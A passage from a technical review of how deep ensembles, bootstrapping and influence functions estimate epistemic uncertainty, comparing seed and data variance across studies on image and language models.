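These violations weaken the link between the theorem and deep ensembles. If the assumptions held, two runs on the same resample would end at nearly the same parameters, because both would almost reach the only solution. The distance between them would be much smaller than 1/√n, which is how far the parameters typically move between resamples. In large datasets, the seed part would then be negligible, and a deep ensemble would show almost no uncertainty, as in linear regression. But in the experiments, the seed part was 1.5 to 9 times as large as the resampling part. The theorem can't explain why deep ensembles work, because most of the measured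 uncertainty comes from a source that vanishes under its assumptions.

The measurements describe how much these networks' predictions vary with the seed and with the weights on the data, whether or not the theorem applies. Whether the total also approximates Bayesian uncertainty in a deep network is an open question.

#### Replacing the replicas with influence functions

Jain and Bates also tried to avoid the refits. They trained one small convolutional network on 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and used influence functions for its last two layers to generate 100 approximate replicas. The resulting uncertainty estimates were correlated with those from Monte Carlo dropout but were about ten times smaller.

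Jain and Bates suggest that a method based on a single trained network misses the variation between seeds. The CIFAR-10 ratio makes this plausible, but the test cannot confirm it because the earlier layers were fixed, which removes part of the data's effect as well. The size of a dropout estimate also depends on the dropout rate, here 50%, so it is not a reliable standard. A better test would compare the approximate replicas with retrained networks.

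In a second experiment they used datamodels that other researchers had already fitted for CIFAR-10. Datamodels are linear formulas that predict a network's output from the weights on its training examples. Again, the estimates ranked test cases much as dropout did but were consistently lower. Here, part of the gap may come from the calculation, which reduced ten classes to two.

### Why the studies disagree

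Neal and colleagues found the opposite of Jain and Bates. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on several datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. To separate the variance due to the seed from the variance due to the data, they trained 100 networks at each width, using ten seeds on each of ten bootstrap resamples. In networks that were already large for their data, the seed variance fell as the width increased. The data variance rose slowly and then levelled off, so it made up most of the total in the widest networks.

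The two studies trained very different networks. Neal and colleagues kept training most of theirs long after they had fitted every training example, for 500 epochs on MNIST, for example. Jain and Bates trained a deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for only 15 epochs. Neal and colleagues report that depth does not affect the variance the way width does. They also explain the fall in seed variance theoretically, but their explanation assumes that every run learns the same values in the few directions that matter for the task. This assumption rules out basins with different functions, which Fort and colleagues observed in image networks. Part of the disagreement comes from the type of bootstrap. Neal and colleagues used ordinary resampling, which more than doubled the ratio on CIFAR-10 when Jain and Bates tried it.

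In the linear model that Neal and colleagues analysed, the data variance is proportional to the noise variance σ² of the outputs, while the seed variance, ‖P⊥x‖²/N, does not depend on the noise. Noisier outputs should therefore raise the data's share of the variance. This prediction fits the results of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who found that bootstrapping helped on CIFAR-10 only after they had corrupted some of the labels.

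Dataset size has a less consistent effect. Sluijterman and colleagues found that the data dominated for small training sets in a protein regression problem, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments the seed dominated even with 5% of the images. The ratio was 0.21 with 2,500 images, 0.22 with 12,500 and 0.11 with all 50,000. The ratio doesn't follow dataset size across the four tasks either. ImageNet has far more images than CIFAR-10 but a higher ratio.

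How much of the network starts from random values may matter more. The two tasks with the highest ratios each had only one or two layers that started at random. In the skin lesion task, these were two new layers on top of fixed features. In the news task, fine-tuning began from a pre-trained model with a new last layer. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the tasks also differ in their data, networks and training.

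### Errors that the replicas share

A correct estimate of both kinds of variance would still leave out bias. Jiménez and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should include bias, because bias also comes from not knowing the true function, and a better model could remove it.

Bias can also distort the estimated noise in regression networks that predict a noise variance along with the mean. If the true function at some input is f, the predicted mean is f̂ and the noise has variance σ², the standard training loss leads the network to predict a noise variance of about

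σ² + (f − f̂)²

For example, if σ² is 0.01 and the mean is wrong by 0.3, the network predicts a noise variance of about 0.10. An analyst would conclude that outcomes there are unpredictable and that more data would not help, although most of that variance comes from the network's error in the mean.

The bootstrap underestimated even the variance on the artificial problem that Jiménez and colleagues used. They compared it with a reference variance from networks trained on freshly simulated datasets with different seeds:

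| Training cases | Reference variance | Bootstrap | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The bootstrap estimates of the standard deviation were, on average, only about 38% of the correct value with 100 cases and 48% with 500. The estimates varied a lot, but the shortfall is large. It is also surprising, because a bootstrap should capture both sources of variance if each replica has a new seed. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the bootstrap is only approximate in small samples and is limited to the observed data. If the dataset has few points where the function changes rapidly, resampling cannot add new ones, whereas a fresh dataset might. Symmetry cannot explain the shortfall, because the comparison involves only predictions.

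Researchers rarely have a reference variance, so they often judge an uncertainty estimate by how well it identifies unfamiliar inputs or likely mistakes. Jiménez and colleagues object that a method can do this well without measuring epistemic uncertainty correctly. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* supports this objection. It found that disagreement between an ensemble's members, however measured, adds little to the ensemble's ability to detect unfamiliar data, and that a single larger network can match the ensemble's uncertainty estimates and robustness to changes in the data. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for instance with held-out data.

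### Language models

Studies of language models, including *PolyPythias*, have mostly varied the seed and kept the dataset fixed. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) treats bootstrapping and changing the seed as separate checks on a result. It notes that recent work often reports the average score over several seeds without the variance.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* also tested how much variation between seeds helps an ensemble of language models with 300 million parameters. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of changing both. Changing the data order helped more, even though it produced slightly less variation in the loss of single models. That difference in variation was too small to be reliable, but it illustrates why the spread of a score is a poor measure of the spread of predictions.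 A score averages over many cases, so two models can have the same loss and still make different mistakes, and an ensemble benefits from those differences.

The closest thing to a full comparison for language models is the news task that Jain and Bates studied, where the resampling part was 0.37 times the seed part. The model had only 14.5 million parameters. Every replica also started from the same pre-trained weights, so the result leaves out any uncertainty from pre-training, including the effect of using a different collection of texts.

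A researcher could measure that effect at the scale of the 300-million-parameter models, which were trained on only 200 million tokens, by resampling the documents in that dataset, training several seeds on each resample and comparing the predicted next-token probabilities. Whole documents would be the natural unit to resample, because the tokens within a document are not independent. Ten resamples with ten seeds each would take 100 training runs, and the researcher would have to correct for the seed variation that remains after averaging the ten seeds for each resample.
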